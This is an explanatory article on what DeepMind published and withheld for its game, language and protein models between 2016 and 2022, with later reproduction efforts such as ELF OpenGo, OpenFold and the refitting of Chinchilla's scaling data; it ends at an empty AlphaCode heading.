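# DeepMind's model release and publication practices, 2016 to 2022

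## What did DeepMind publish, and what did it keep, with AlphaGo and AlphaStar?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google has owned since 2014. Between 2016 and 2022 its researchers built some of the best-known AI systems of the period, from the Go program AlphaGo to the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2. They described these systems in long technical papers, several of them in *Nature* and *Science*, but DeepMind mostly did not release the systems themselves. For example, people outside the company could not download AlphaGo and play against it.

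These systems are neural networks, and a lab can publish a neural network's weights, training code and inference code separately. The weights are the numbers the network learns in training. Training code produces the weights from data, and inference code runs the finished model. Each of the three is useful to outsiders in a different way.

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
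| Paper | A written account of the method and results | Learn the idea, criticise the evidence, attempt a rebuild |
| Pseudocode | A readable outline of an algorithm that cannot run as it stands | Settle many details that prose leaves vague, then write the real software |
| Training code | Software that produces the weights from data | Repeat or change the training, given data and enough computing power |
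| Inference code | Software that runs a trained model | Very little without the weights |
| Weights | The numbers the model learned | Use, test and modify the model, given code to run it |
| Data | Training examples, or records of what the system did | Train other models, or study the system's behaviour second-hand |
| Test environment | The game, simulator or set of tasks | Build a rival system and measure it under the same conditions |

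Weights are usually the most expensive part of a model to replace, because remaking them means paying for the whole training run again. DeepMind's game-playing programs are useful first cases because misuse was not a serious worry in deciding what to release.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. It has far too many possible continuations for the search methods that had worked in chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, which used a "policy network" to select moves, a "value network" to evaluate positions, and a tree search to look ahead. DeepMind published this method but did not release the program. Three years later, a Facebook team (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) wrote in *ELF OpenGo* that missing code and models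 still made the AlphaGo line of work very difficult to reproduce or improve.

The 2016 paper described the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, not the one that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The later version had larger networks and a value network trained in a different way. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) set out those differences in one paragraph of its methods section, nineteen months after the Lee Sedol match. It also gave the first account of AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals in January 2017.

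AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explained that this was useful because human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. A single network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses those outputs to look ahead and produce better move probabilities. The program plays itself using the improved probabilities, and training then adjusts the network's outputs to be closer to the search's move probabilities and the actual winner of each game. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger.

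As a recipe, the paper is unusually full. It gives the size of the network, the number of self-play games (4.9 million in the three-day run), the size of each training batch (2,048 positions, drawn from the latest 500,000 games) and the 400-game trial that a new network had to win by more than 55% before it replaced the old one. Even so, there are holes. In each simulated line of play the search picks the move with the highest sum of two terms: the average value found so far, and a bonus for exploration,

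$$U(s,a) = c_{puct}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here P is the network's initial probability for move *a* in position *s*, and N is the number of times the search has tried a move. The larger the constant c_puct, the more the program explores neglected moves instead of concentrating on those that already look good. Silver and colleagues said they tuned the search parameters automatically, and tuned them again for a larger network, but as the Facebook team found, they did not give the value of c_puct. They also did not say how many machines generated the self-play games, so outsiders could not work out the total cost.

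AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). A preliminary paper appeared in December 2017, and the full paper was published in *Science* a year later. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) included pseudocode for the whole algorithm, which the AlphaGo papers had lacked. The launch post, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), linked to 210 chess games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, and 100 shogi games against Elmo, its counterpart in shogi. The paper's availability statement mentions neither runnable code nor weights.

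After the preliminary AlphaZero paper, many "cried foul", ChessBase recalled in *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last*. They objected that AlphaZero had run on a "supercomputer" while Stockfish had not, and that DeepMind had crippled Stockfish. The full paper addressed much of this criticism. Silver and colleagues gave Stockfish the hardware used in a computer chess championship and three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. They also added matches against a newer Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book. But only DeepMind could run such tests. Sceptics could replay the published moves but could not play AlphaZero against a version of Stockfish they had chosen. Some outsiders saw more, including the chess writers Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, who had analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games for a book.

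A runnable AlphaZero later appeared in OpenSpiel, DeepMind's open library of games and learning algorithms. The documentation, OpenSpiel's *Alpha Zero*, describes it as a re-implementation "for illustrative purposes" that can handle games like Connect Four but is not designed for superhuman Go or chess.

### AlphaStar and the StarCraft II environment

With StarCraft II, DeepMind changed the order and opened the test environment first. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. In August 2017 DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard Entertainment, released research tools for it. Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017), in *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, listed a programming interface to the game, 65,000 anonymised replays of human games (with more than half a million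 promised within weeks), DeepMind's own open-source toolset PySC2 and some small practice games. They hoped the tools would speed up research and make it easier for others to work on the frontier of the field.

At that point DeepMind had no strong player to protect. Its trained baseline agents could not win a single full game against the easiest opponent built into StarCraft II. DeepMind gave up little by sharing the environment at that stage and stood to gain a good deal, since other groups' progress would be measurable on the same game. The release was still valuable to those groups, who got replays and an interface they could not easily have made themselves.

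Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar had reached the game's top league with all three playable races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. In the paper's availability statements, they supplied the raw results and replays of every game AlphaStar had played online. They also pointed to the 2017 environment, the human replays AlphaStar had learned from, pseudocode for each of its three learning components, and a file detailing the network and its settings. This was more than the AlphaGo papers offered, but it did not include the weights or a program that could play StarCraft.

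According to the same paper, DeepMind trained twelve agents in parallel for 44 days. Each agent used 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs (the company's own AI chips) and had 16,000 games running at once. Few university groups could have paid for that. But the finished AlphaStar needed 55 million weights to play, and each agent ran on a single high-end consumer graphics card, so a hobbyist could have used it if DeepMind had released the weights.

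In 2023 DeepMind released part of the AlphaStar code. The package contains network architectures, tools for reading replay data, and scripts for evaluation and for offline training, in which an agent learns from recorded games alone. According to the accompanying notes, it includes no code for online reinforcement learning, the stage in which agents improve by playing. Vinyals and colleagues had found that imitating human replays placed AlphaStar above 84% of ranked players. Its further improvement came from online reinforcement learning in a "league", where the main agents played one another, their own past versions and specialised opponents trained to find their weaknesses.

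### Is a paper enough?

ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, is the best available test of how much an outside team can reproduce from a published description. Tian and colleagues followed AlphaZero's published training details where they could, but otherwise had to make their own choices or borrow from the AlphaGo Zero paper.

| Setting | What it does | DeepMind's papers | ELF OpenGo's choice |
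|---|---|---|---|
| Search constant (c_puct) | Balances new moves against moves that already look good | No value | 1.5 |
| Virtual loss | Marks down a line that one search thread is exploring, so that parallel threads look elsewhere | No value | 1.0 |
| Replay buffer | Sets how many recent games training draws on | 500,000 for AlphaGo Zero, no value for AlphaZero | 500,000 |
| Temperature in training | Sets how sharply the training target favours the search's top move | Ambiguous | 1 for every move |

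With these choices, the training run reached superhuman strength after 9 days on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs), equivalent to roughly 49 years on one GPU. The run lasted about 16 days in all.

ELF OpenGo's most quoted result, 20 wins and no losses against four of the world's top 30 professionals, came from an earlier prototype. Facebook trained that network in April 2018 and changed the code during training, so even Facebook could not reproduce it. In the matches, the program had 50 seconds a move and the professionals had unlimited time. The later, documented network did not play those professionals, but it rated about 150 Elo points above the prototype (a gap of 200 corresponds to winning three games in four), so the claim that it is superhuman is well founded. Facebook trained the prototype six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper and eight months before DeepMind published AlphaZero's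 pseudocode, so a well-funded team could build a superhuman Go program from a prose description, without the pseudocode.

Facebook then released the trained models, the training code and a record of 20 million self-play games, all of which DeepMind had kept private for its own system. The rebuild also clarified points that the original papers had left obscure. Silver and colleagues had written that AlphaGo Zero's learning "progressed smoothly", without the oscillations that earlier work had suggested. Facebook's team saw large swings in their model's strength against other models. They also showed that the usual measure of progress, a rating based on games between successive versions, can rise steadily while the model gets worse against older versions. AlphaGo Zero was late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, and ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them.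 None of this refutes DeepMind's account, since Facebook trained a different network with the AlphaZero variant of the method. But it shows the kind of question that outsiders can investigate when they have a model to examine, which they did not have for AlphaGo Zero.

The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto wrote Leela Zero, an open-source program that closely follows the AlphaGo Zero paper. With DeepMind's weights, it would have been about as strong as the original on comparable hardware. Recomputing those weights on commodity hardware would have taken an estimated 1,700 years, so the project divided the work among volunteers' computers. According to Tian and colleagues, this crowd-sourcing achieved superhuman play, and Leela Zero was the strongest open-source Go program in the spring of 2018, until Facebook's prototype beat it by 980 games to 18. Several other open projects, including PhoenixGo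 and MiniGo, reached about Leela Zero's level.

DeepMind's StarCraft II results proved harder to reproduce than its Go results. In 2021 Ruo-Ze Liu and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar from its paper and pseudocode under the name mini-AlphaStar, with much smaller settings so that it could train on modest hardware. Their agent was far weaker than the original. A smaller copy trained with a fraction of the computing power should be weaker however good the instructions are, so the gap is not evidence that the pseudocode was inadequate. With Go, a company with thousands of processors and a crowd of volunteers had each trained replacements for the missing weights, but mini-AlphaStar had neither kind of support.

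### How unusual was this, and why did DeepMind do it?

Withholding code was common in the field. In their *State of AI Report* for 2020, Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth reported that only 15% of AI papers came with code, and named DeepMind and OpenAI among the organisations that did not publish all of theirs. That figure counts a minor workshop paper the same as AlphaZero, and it covers only code, although the weights were the expensive part of these systems to replace. Facebook is a closer comparison because its laboratory also belonged to a large company and worked on the same algorithm, and it released both the code and the weights.

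DeepMind does not seem to have explained at the time why it withheld some material. The availability statements for AlphaZero and AlphaStar list what was supplied and do not mention the rest. The AlphaZero launch post offers games to download but does not mention code. The decision can be explained without a concern about misuse, as the worst obvious misuse of a superhuman Go or StarCraft program is cheating in online games.

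Other explanations are inferences. Benaich and Hogarth suggested that big technology companies' code is usually tied to private infrastructure that they cannot release. This fits the training code well, because AlphaStar's training depended on Google's chips and a purpose-built system of distributed workers, and Facebook had to do its own engineering to run AlphaZero's method on commodity hardware. The explanation is much weaker for the weights, since a network that plays on one consumer graphics card needs only a modest program around it.

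Commercial interest may also explain why DeepMind kept the weights. DeepMind listed three patent applications in the AlphaZero paper, and four of AlphaStar's authors declared a provisional one. The filings show that the company saw possible value in the methods, but a patent application discloses the method, and nothing in these papers connects the filings to the missing weights. DeepMind may also have seen little reason to do the extra work of a release once the paper was out. The public record does not settle which of these reasons mattered most, but it does show that DeepMind was already publishing its methods and keeping its weights years before it had a large language model, such as Gopher, that could raise fears of misuse.

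## Why did Gopher, Chinchilla and Gato stay inside DeepMind?

AlphaGo and AlphaStar could do little harm outside their games, but a large language model that writes fluent text on any subject can also write abuse, scams or propaganda. Such a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. Between December 2021 and May 2022, DeepMind published papers on two language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and on Gato, which applies the same technique to games and robots as well as text. DeepMind did not release the weights of any of the three.

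Each paper includes a model card, a standard form on which developers state a model's intended uses, intended users, tests and risks. The cards are clear about who could use the models but give almost no reasons for limiting access.

### What DeepMind published about each model

Gopher has 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 152 tasks, and it beat earlier language models on about 81% of those with comparable results. The model card dates Gopher to December 2020, a year before the paper, and lists its intended users as "DeepMind researchers", followed by "We will not make this model available publicly."

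DeepMind also withheld the training text. It trained Gopher on MassiveText, a 10.5-terabyte collection of web pages, books, news articles and code. The paper includes a datasheet, the equivalent of a model card for a dataset. In it, DeepMind answered "No", without explanation, when asked whether it would distribute the data to third parties and whether the software that cleaned the data was available.

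The Gopher paper nevertheless gives the data-cleaning rules in detail. Rae and colleagues kept a web page only if it had between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. At least 80% of the words had to contain a letter, and the page had to include at least two of eight common English words, such as "the" and "with". They also set thirteen limits on repetition, one of which removed any page where more than 30% of the lines were duplicates. If two documents shared too many 13-word sequences, the researchers deleted one.

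When the team trained small models on web text at successive stages of cleaning, the quality filters produced a large improvement and removing duplicates produced another. An outside programmer could write most of the filters from the description, though not Google's SafeSearch, which DeepMind used to remove explicit pages. The raw text was harder to replace, because 85% of the text used to train Gopher came from web pages, books and news that DeepMind had assembled itself. Wikipedia and C4, a public collection of web text, made up only 12%, and openly licensed code made up the other 3%.

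*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) described Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher at a quarter of its size. Chinchilla's model card, dated March 2022, repeats Gopher's sentence about availability word for word. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the smaller size "greatly facilitates downstream uses on smaller hardware", but nobody outside DeepMind had access to the model.

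Gato followed in May 2022. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one network on 604 tasks. With the same weights, it could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, and on more than 450 of the tasks it reached over half the score of a specialist program. Reed and colleagues again named DeepMind researchers as the intended users. They ruled out commercial use and strictly prohibited military use, but they also wrote that they were not deploying Gato to any users. A ban on military use would normally be a licence condition for outsiders, but because Gato had no outside users, this one could bind only DeepMind.

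| Model | Weights | Date on card | Position on outside use | Memory to hold the weights, at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | December 2020 | "We will not make this model available publicly" | 560 GB |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | March 2022 | The same sentence | 140 GB |
| Gato | 1.18 billion | May 2022 | Not deployed to any users, no commercial or military use | 2.4 GB |

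### Stated and inferred reasons

Neither Gopher's model card nor Chinchilla's explains why DeepMind kept the model private. The closest thing to an explanation is the Gopher paper's discussion of safety, which lists dangers such as memorised training data, bias and toxic language. Rae and colleagues had seen some of these themselves. Larger versions of the model were more likely to answer a toxic prompt with toxic text. In parallel work, researchers used Gopher to generate hostile questions for a chatbot version of the same model, which responded with insults and discriminatory jokes.

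Rae and colleagues argued that developers may do better to handle many of these harms "downstream", when they adapt a model to a particular use after its main training. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, while a later correction is quick. The right behaviour also depends on the application. A chatbot should avoid toxic language, but a translation system may have to reproduce it and a moderation tool has to recognise it. The downstream measures they listed included fine-tuning (further training for a specific purpose), monitoring, and "controlled or staged release strategies".

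This argument gives developers a reason to keep control of a model, because they cannot monitor or correct copies that strangers have downloaded. But it does not require withholding the model altogether. DeepMind could have let selected universities test Gopher, or begun a staged release with a smaller model. The paper covers five smaller models of the same family, which DeepMind also kept private. Four of them were smaller than GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in full in 2019. Rae and colleagues also accepted that whether a given harm is best handled downstream is an empirical question, which outside researchers could have helped to answer if they had had the model.

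Reed and colleagues came closer to stating a reason. They wrote that the tools for reducing the harms of generalist agents were underdeveloped and needed more research before anyone deployed such agents. Among other things, they worried that people would trust a human-seeming robot too much, and that behaviour learned in one setting, such as fighting in an arcade game, might carry over to another. These are good reasons not to build Gato into products, but weaker reasons to keep the weights from researchers, who need models to study how to reduce harms.

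Other explanations are inferences, and the best one for MassiveText is concern over data rights. The datasheet restricts only the GitHub code to permissive licences. The books date from 1500 to 2008, so many were still in copyright, as were probably most of the news articles. Rae and colleagues also thought it likely that the data included personal information. Distributing this data would have carried more legal risk than training on it privately. This concern applies less to the weights, although large models can memorise and repeat passages.

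DeepMind published the rules its filtering software followed but withheld the software itself, which neither copyright nor the risk of misuse explains. As with the game-playing code, the software may have depended on private infrastructure, preparing it for release may have been too much work, or DeepMind may not have wanted to help competitors.

The hardware needed to run the models does not explain much either. Few outsiders could have run Gopher, whose weights alone take up 560 gigabytes of memory, but that would explain low demand for the model rather than a refusal to share it. Gato would have fit on a gaming computer's graphics card, because Reed and colleagues had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

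Competition would explain all three cases, though the evidence is indirect. DeepMind did not publicly discuss Gopher for a year after the date on its model card, while OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a smaller model. Releasing Gopher's weights would have given any competitor a stronger model for free. But DeepMind also had to complete evaluations on 152 tasks and a long safety analysis that year, so the delay does not show that competition was the motive.

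### The decision to publish Chinchilla's findings

In Chinchilla's case, publishing the paper may have mattered more than withholding the weights. Hoffmann and colleagues had asked how a lab should spend a fixed amount of computing power on training. It can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text, because the total computation C is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model reads. If the model is too large, it sees too little text to make good use of its capacity. If it is too small, additional text does less and less to improve it.

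The standard advice on balancing model size against training text came from a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They recommended using a tenfold increase in computing power to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion tokens for Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also needed much less computing power to run.

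By publishing the Chinchilla paper but keeping the model, DeepMind gave the most help to the labs best able to compete with it. The weights would have given a competitor one good model, which newer ones would soon have overtaken. The paper's finding, that a fixed computing budget is best used by training on about 20 tokens of text for each weight, applied to every model the competitor trained afterwards. Universities and small companies could have used the weights immediately, but they had little use for the finding because they could not afford to train large models.

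Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told TIME magazine that an internal ethics board had debated whether to publish the findings. He said one reason for publishing was that others already knew about them. The debate was about the findings, so it is not evidence of why DeepMind did not release the weights.

Hassabis's reason makes sense if it was true, because silence would then have held back only the labs that had not yet found out. But the models announced by then give it little support. In Hoffmann and colleagues' survey, GPT-3, Gopher and Jurassic-1 had each been trained on about 300 billion tokens, and a model with 530 billion weights had been trained on only 270 billion. Some labs may have already known the finding and not yet acted on it, but Hoffmann and colleagues' paper probably told many of its readers something new. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil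 and colleagues (2024) wrote that it had informed the training of Google's Gemini models and had probably guided many others. They also noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had since found a similar relationship, though it varied with the quality of the text.

### What the missing data cost

Hoffmann and colleagues called their methods "easy to reproduce" in new settings, and other labs did reach similar results with their own models. Checking the original result was harder because DeepMind published its training results as points on charts, not as a table of numbers. The result was worth checking because the paper's three ways of estimating the best balance between model size and amount of training text give widely different answers for a model with 67 billion weights.

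| Method | How it works | Recommended text | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | Train models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, and find which does best at each level of computation | 1.5 trillion tokens | 22 |
| Fixed budgets | Set nine computing budgets, vary the model size within each, and find the best size | 1.7 trillion tokens | 25 |
| Fitted formula | Fit one equation to the results of all the runs | 4.1 trillion tokens | 61 |

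A lab that trusted the fitted formula would have spent about three times as much computation on a 67-billion-weight model as one that trusted the training curves. The formula is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the model's "loss", which measures how badly it predicts text. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the formula favoured smaller models than their other methods did. They attributed this to a slight curve in the results at large scale, which influenced the formula more than the other methods.

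Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI found a different cause. They did not have the data, so they recovered it from one of the paper's charts, where each point represents a training run. They converted the chart into a format that gives every point's exact position and colour. They read the model size and computation used from the position, and the loss, to within about 0.01, from the colour. This gave them 245 usable points from the original 400 or more. They excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

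Their version fitted the points much better than DeepMind's. It implied about 20 tokens per weight, matching the other two methods and how DeepMind had trained Chinchilla. They calculated that the published version implied about 70.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the formula's poor fit to two faults. First, the paper rounds β to 0.28. They found the more precise value, 0.2849, in comments that DeepMind's researchers had left in the paper's source file, and the difference changes the formula's third term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Second, DeepMind's fitting program stopped before it had found the best answer. Such programs adjust a formula's numbers repeatedly until the total error stops falling, but DeepMind's code averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made each improvement look tiny. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues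 published their first version.

The second fault went uncorrected for two years in one of the field's most influential papers. Readers could have seen it in the code or suspected it after refitting the data, but they could not have found it in the paper, where the printed equation adds the errors up. The one visible clue was the narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for the rate at which model size should grow with computation. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their own range was roughly 50 times wider.

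The main conclusion did not depend on the formula, since the other two methods and Chinchilla's performance supported it. But researchers still had to reconstruct the missing details. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used a standard method to recalculate the sizes of 50 models from the dimensions published in the Chinchilla paper. None matched the size the paper lists, and the gap averaged 7.4% and reached 15.2%. A modified calculation matched 44 of the listed sizes, but Schaeffer and colleagues could not tell which set of sizes DeepMind had used in its analysis.

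They therefore repeated the analysis with all three sets, using Epoch AI's code, and each time still got about 20 tokens per weight. They also tested the result by introducing deliberate errors. Overstating or understating every model's size by the same percentage changed the recommended ratio but left it steady as computing budgets grew. Adding the same number of weights to every model made the ratio rise or fall with the budget, which was more serious. The real discrepancies were too small to matter in this way.

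Researchers were still recovering the data from charts in 2026. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a method for reading numbers out of published charts and tests it on Chinchilla. The method extracted 115 points from the chart of training runs with fixed compute budgets, which the paper calls the only public record of those runs. A fit to these points again supported increasing model size and training text together, and again gave a range more than 40 times wider than the one DeepMind reported.

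## Why did DeepMind open AlphaFold 2 and the AlphaCode dataset?

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is the main exception to DeepMind's habit of keeping its model weights private, because anyone can download and run it. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the way the chain folds largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take years. In 2020 biologists had the amino acid sequences of about 180 million proteins but the structures of only about 170,000.

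### From the CASP result to the release

Every two years, research teams test their methods for predicting protein structures at CASP, a contest that uses structures that laboratories have recently determined but not yet published. On 30 November 2020 the organisers released the results of the fourteenth round. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). John Moult, who co-founded the contest, regards a score of about 90 as competitive with experiment. The next best method's typical error was about three times as large as AlphaFold 2's, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues later reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

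DeepMind announced that it was preparing a paper and "exploring how best to provide broader access to the system". The next day its researchers gave a short talk at the CASP meeting. They promised a paper and software for researchers but said little else, according to a *Nature* news story that Portside reposted as *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*. David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, recalled "a fair amount of doom and gloom" among academics, who did not know how to keep working on a problem that someone else had solved in private.

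Baker's group used ideas from the talk to build its own program, RoseTTAFold, and posted a preprint on 15 June 2021. RoseTTAFold was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2 and much better than the other CASP entries. In about a month, its public server predicted more than 5,000 structures for around 500 people. As with Go, a capable outside team had come close to DeepMind's result from a description alone, this time a much less detailed one. Minkyung Baek, who worked on RoseTTAFold, thought the remaining gap might be due to DeepMind's engineering expertise, since Baker's laboratory had no deep-learning engineers.

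On 18 June Demis Hassabis wrote on Twitter that DeepMind's full paper was under review and would come with open-source code. *Nature* published it on 15 July, the same day *Science* published the RoseTTAFold paper. A week later, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research body, opened a free database of more than 350,000 predicted structures. Hassabis wrote in *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world’s hands* that it covered nearly every human protein and the proteins of 20 other organisms. By July 2022 the database had grown to over 200 million structures, covering nearly all the proteins known to science.

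### What DeepMind opened and what it kept

Jumper and colleagues released AlphaFold 2's source code, its trained weights and a script for running it, and included 32 pseudocode algorithms in a supplement. After searching genetic databases, a biologist with a suitable graphics card could run the network on a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute. The released weights meant that outsiders did not have to train the network themselves, contrary to a report in Fortune (2021).

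At first, companies could use AlphaFold 2's code but not its weights. The code had a permissive licence that allowed commercial use, but the original terms, preserved in Alvarez's *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main*, offered the weights "for non-commercial use only". DeepMind's online notebook for running AlphaFold 2 applied the same restriction to its predictions. DeepMind removed the restriction in January 2022. Google DeepMind's *Releases* lists the change to a licence that permits any use with attribution under version 2.1.2, and Institut Pasteur's copy of that version is dated 28 January.

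More biologists probably used the database than the weights, since looking up a structure takes no programming skill. Anyone who wanted to study a newly designed protein or build AlphaFold 2 into other software still needed the weights.

DeepMind did not release AlphaFold 2's training code or some of its prepared training data, including the finished alignments. An alignment lines up a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms so that the network can compare matching positions. Positions that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. The raw sequences were public, but aligning them for a whole training set takes a great deal of computing.

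### What OpenFold added

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) described a reimplementation that filled both gaps. They wrote training code, rebuilt the alignments and trained a new network for about 50,000 GPU-hours. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the rebuilt data, reports that the network averaged 73.8 on proteins from the next CASP contest and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

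OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, still depended on DeepMind's weights. DeepMind had expanded its training set with structures predicted by an earlier version of its network. To avoid training such a network, the OpenFold team used AlphaFold 2 to predict about 270,000 structures. The teams that rebuilt AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had no DeepMind weights to use.

With training code, Ahdritz and colleagues could run experiments that the finished weights alone did not allow. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1 by comparing distances between atoms in the predicted and real structures.

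- **Training time:** The network reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of the full training time, so other groups could test new designs cheaply.
- **Amount of data:** A network trained on 10,000 protein chains, about 7.6% of the data, passed 0.81, while one trained on everything peaked at 0.83. With only 1,000 chains, the network scored 0.64, slightly above the median for the first AlphaFold at CASP in 2018.
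- **Unfamiliar shapes:** Two of the commonest local shapes in proteins are coils called helices and flat arrangements called sheets. Networks that had trained almost entirely on one of these still scored above 0.7 on proteins containing both.

The results on small datasets matter for molecules such as RNA, because the main public archive held only 1,664 RNA structures. But all these networks also used sequence alignments, which contain a lot of indirect information about structure. Ahdritz and colleagues cautioned that nobody had shown the design would work on problems without the evolutionary information in alignments.

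The work also exposed gaps in DeepMind's description. Ahdritz and colleagues started from the same sequence database as DeepMind but got 270,262 alignments for the additional training set, while DeepMind had 355,993. They suspected that they had interpreted an ambiguous filtering step differently. Some of their training runs also stalled at an accuracy of 0.30 to 0.35 for thousands of steps. They fixed this by changing how the program capped large errors, but without DeepMind's training code they could not tell whether the fault lay in their own code or in DeepMind's method.

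The missing code also gave DeepMind a head start on later models. DeepMind retrained AlphaFold 2 on groups of proteins that bind together and produced AlphaFold-Multimer, the leading program for predicting such complexes. Ahdritz and colleagues noted that until recently only DeepMind had been able to retrain the network in this way.

Researchers who wanted to know what data AlphaFold 2 was trained on also had to use substitutes. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* examines proteins that can take two different shapes. To check whether AlphaFold 2 had probably been trained on both shapes, the researchers searched OpenFold's list of training structures and found them all there. This evidence is only indirect, because OpenFold's data ran to December 2021, while Jumper and colleagues had used structures released by April 2018.

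### Why DeepMind released AlphaFold 2

DeepMind explained its decision to open AlphaFold 2 much more fully than its decisions about Gopher or AlphaStar. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) says that the company consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields including biology, biosecurity and human rights. DeepMind was cautious at first, but the discussions made it clearer that AlphaFold 2 would not make it "meaningfully easier" to cause harm with proteins, because many practical barriers remained. Many of the experts also argued that free and widespread access would bring the greatest benefit. An internal review committee then endorsed the releases.

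The consultation seems to have affected DeepMind's decisions. The company had considered leaving out predictions in which AlphaFold 2 had low confidence, but the experts persuaded it to include them with clear labels. However, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote their account fourteen months after the release and did not name the experts or list the practical barriers, so outsiders cannot examine the risk assessment.

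The low perceived risk of misuse explains better than the benefit to science why DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 but not the weights of Gopher, which would also have helped researchers. Unlike fluent text, a protein structure is useful mainly to people with a laboratory. AlphaFold 2 was also trained on public data, so releasing it did not raise the copyright and privacy questions that surrounded Gopher's training text. The main beneficiaries were biologists, few of whom competed with DeepMind in building AI. DeepMind stated the point about misuse, while the points about data and competitors are inferences.

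DeepMind probably planned to open its code before RoseTTAFold appeared. Some observers thought RoseTTAFold had forced the decision, and Hassabis's tweet did come three days after Baker's preprint. But DeepMind had submitted its paper to *Nature* on 11 May, as *Without Code for DeepMind's Protein AI, One Lab Wrote Its Own* (2021) reports, and had promised software at the CASP meeting. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that open-sourcing was DeepMind's plan "well before RoseTTAFold was preprinted". His account is strong evidence because he reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had publicly questioned whether DeepMind would disclose its method. RoseTTAFold may still have influenced when Hassabis tweeted, and it reduced what DeepMind could gain by withholding the code.

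*Nature*'s rules cannot have been decisive either, since the journal had published the AlphaGo and AlphaStar papers without weights. Expectations among structural biologists may have mattered more. DeepMind had released code with its paper on the first AlphaFold, and the network's training data came from decades of other people's experiments. DeepMind said it had pledged at CASP to share its methods, but no statement shows how much pressure it felt to make that pledge.

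DeepMind had a commercial interest in keeping AlphaFold 2 private. Jumper and colleagues declared seven pending patent applications, and DeepMind later launched a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, to build on the research. Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold free reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, Scientific American, August 2026).

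### AlphaCode's dataset without AlphaCode

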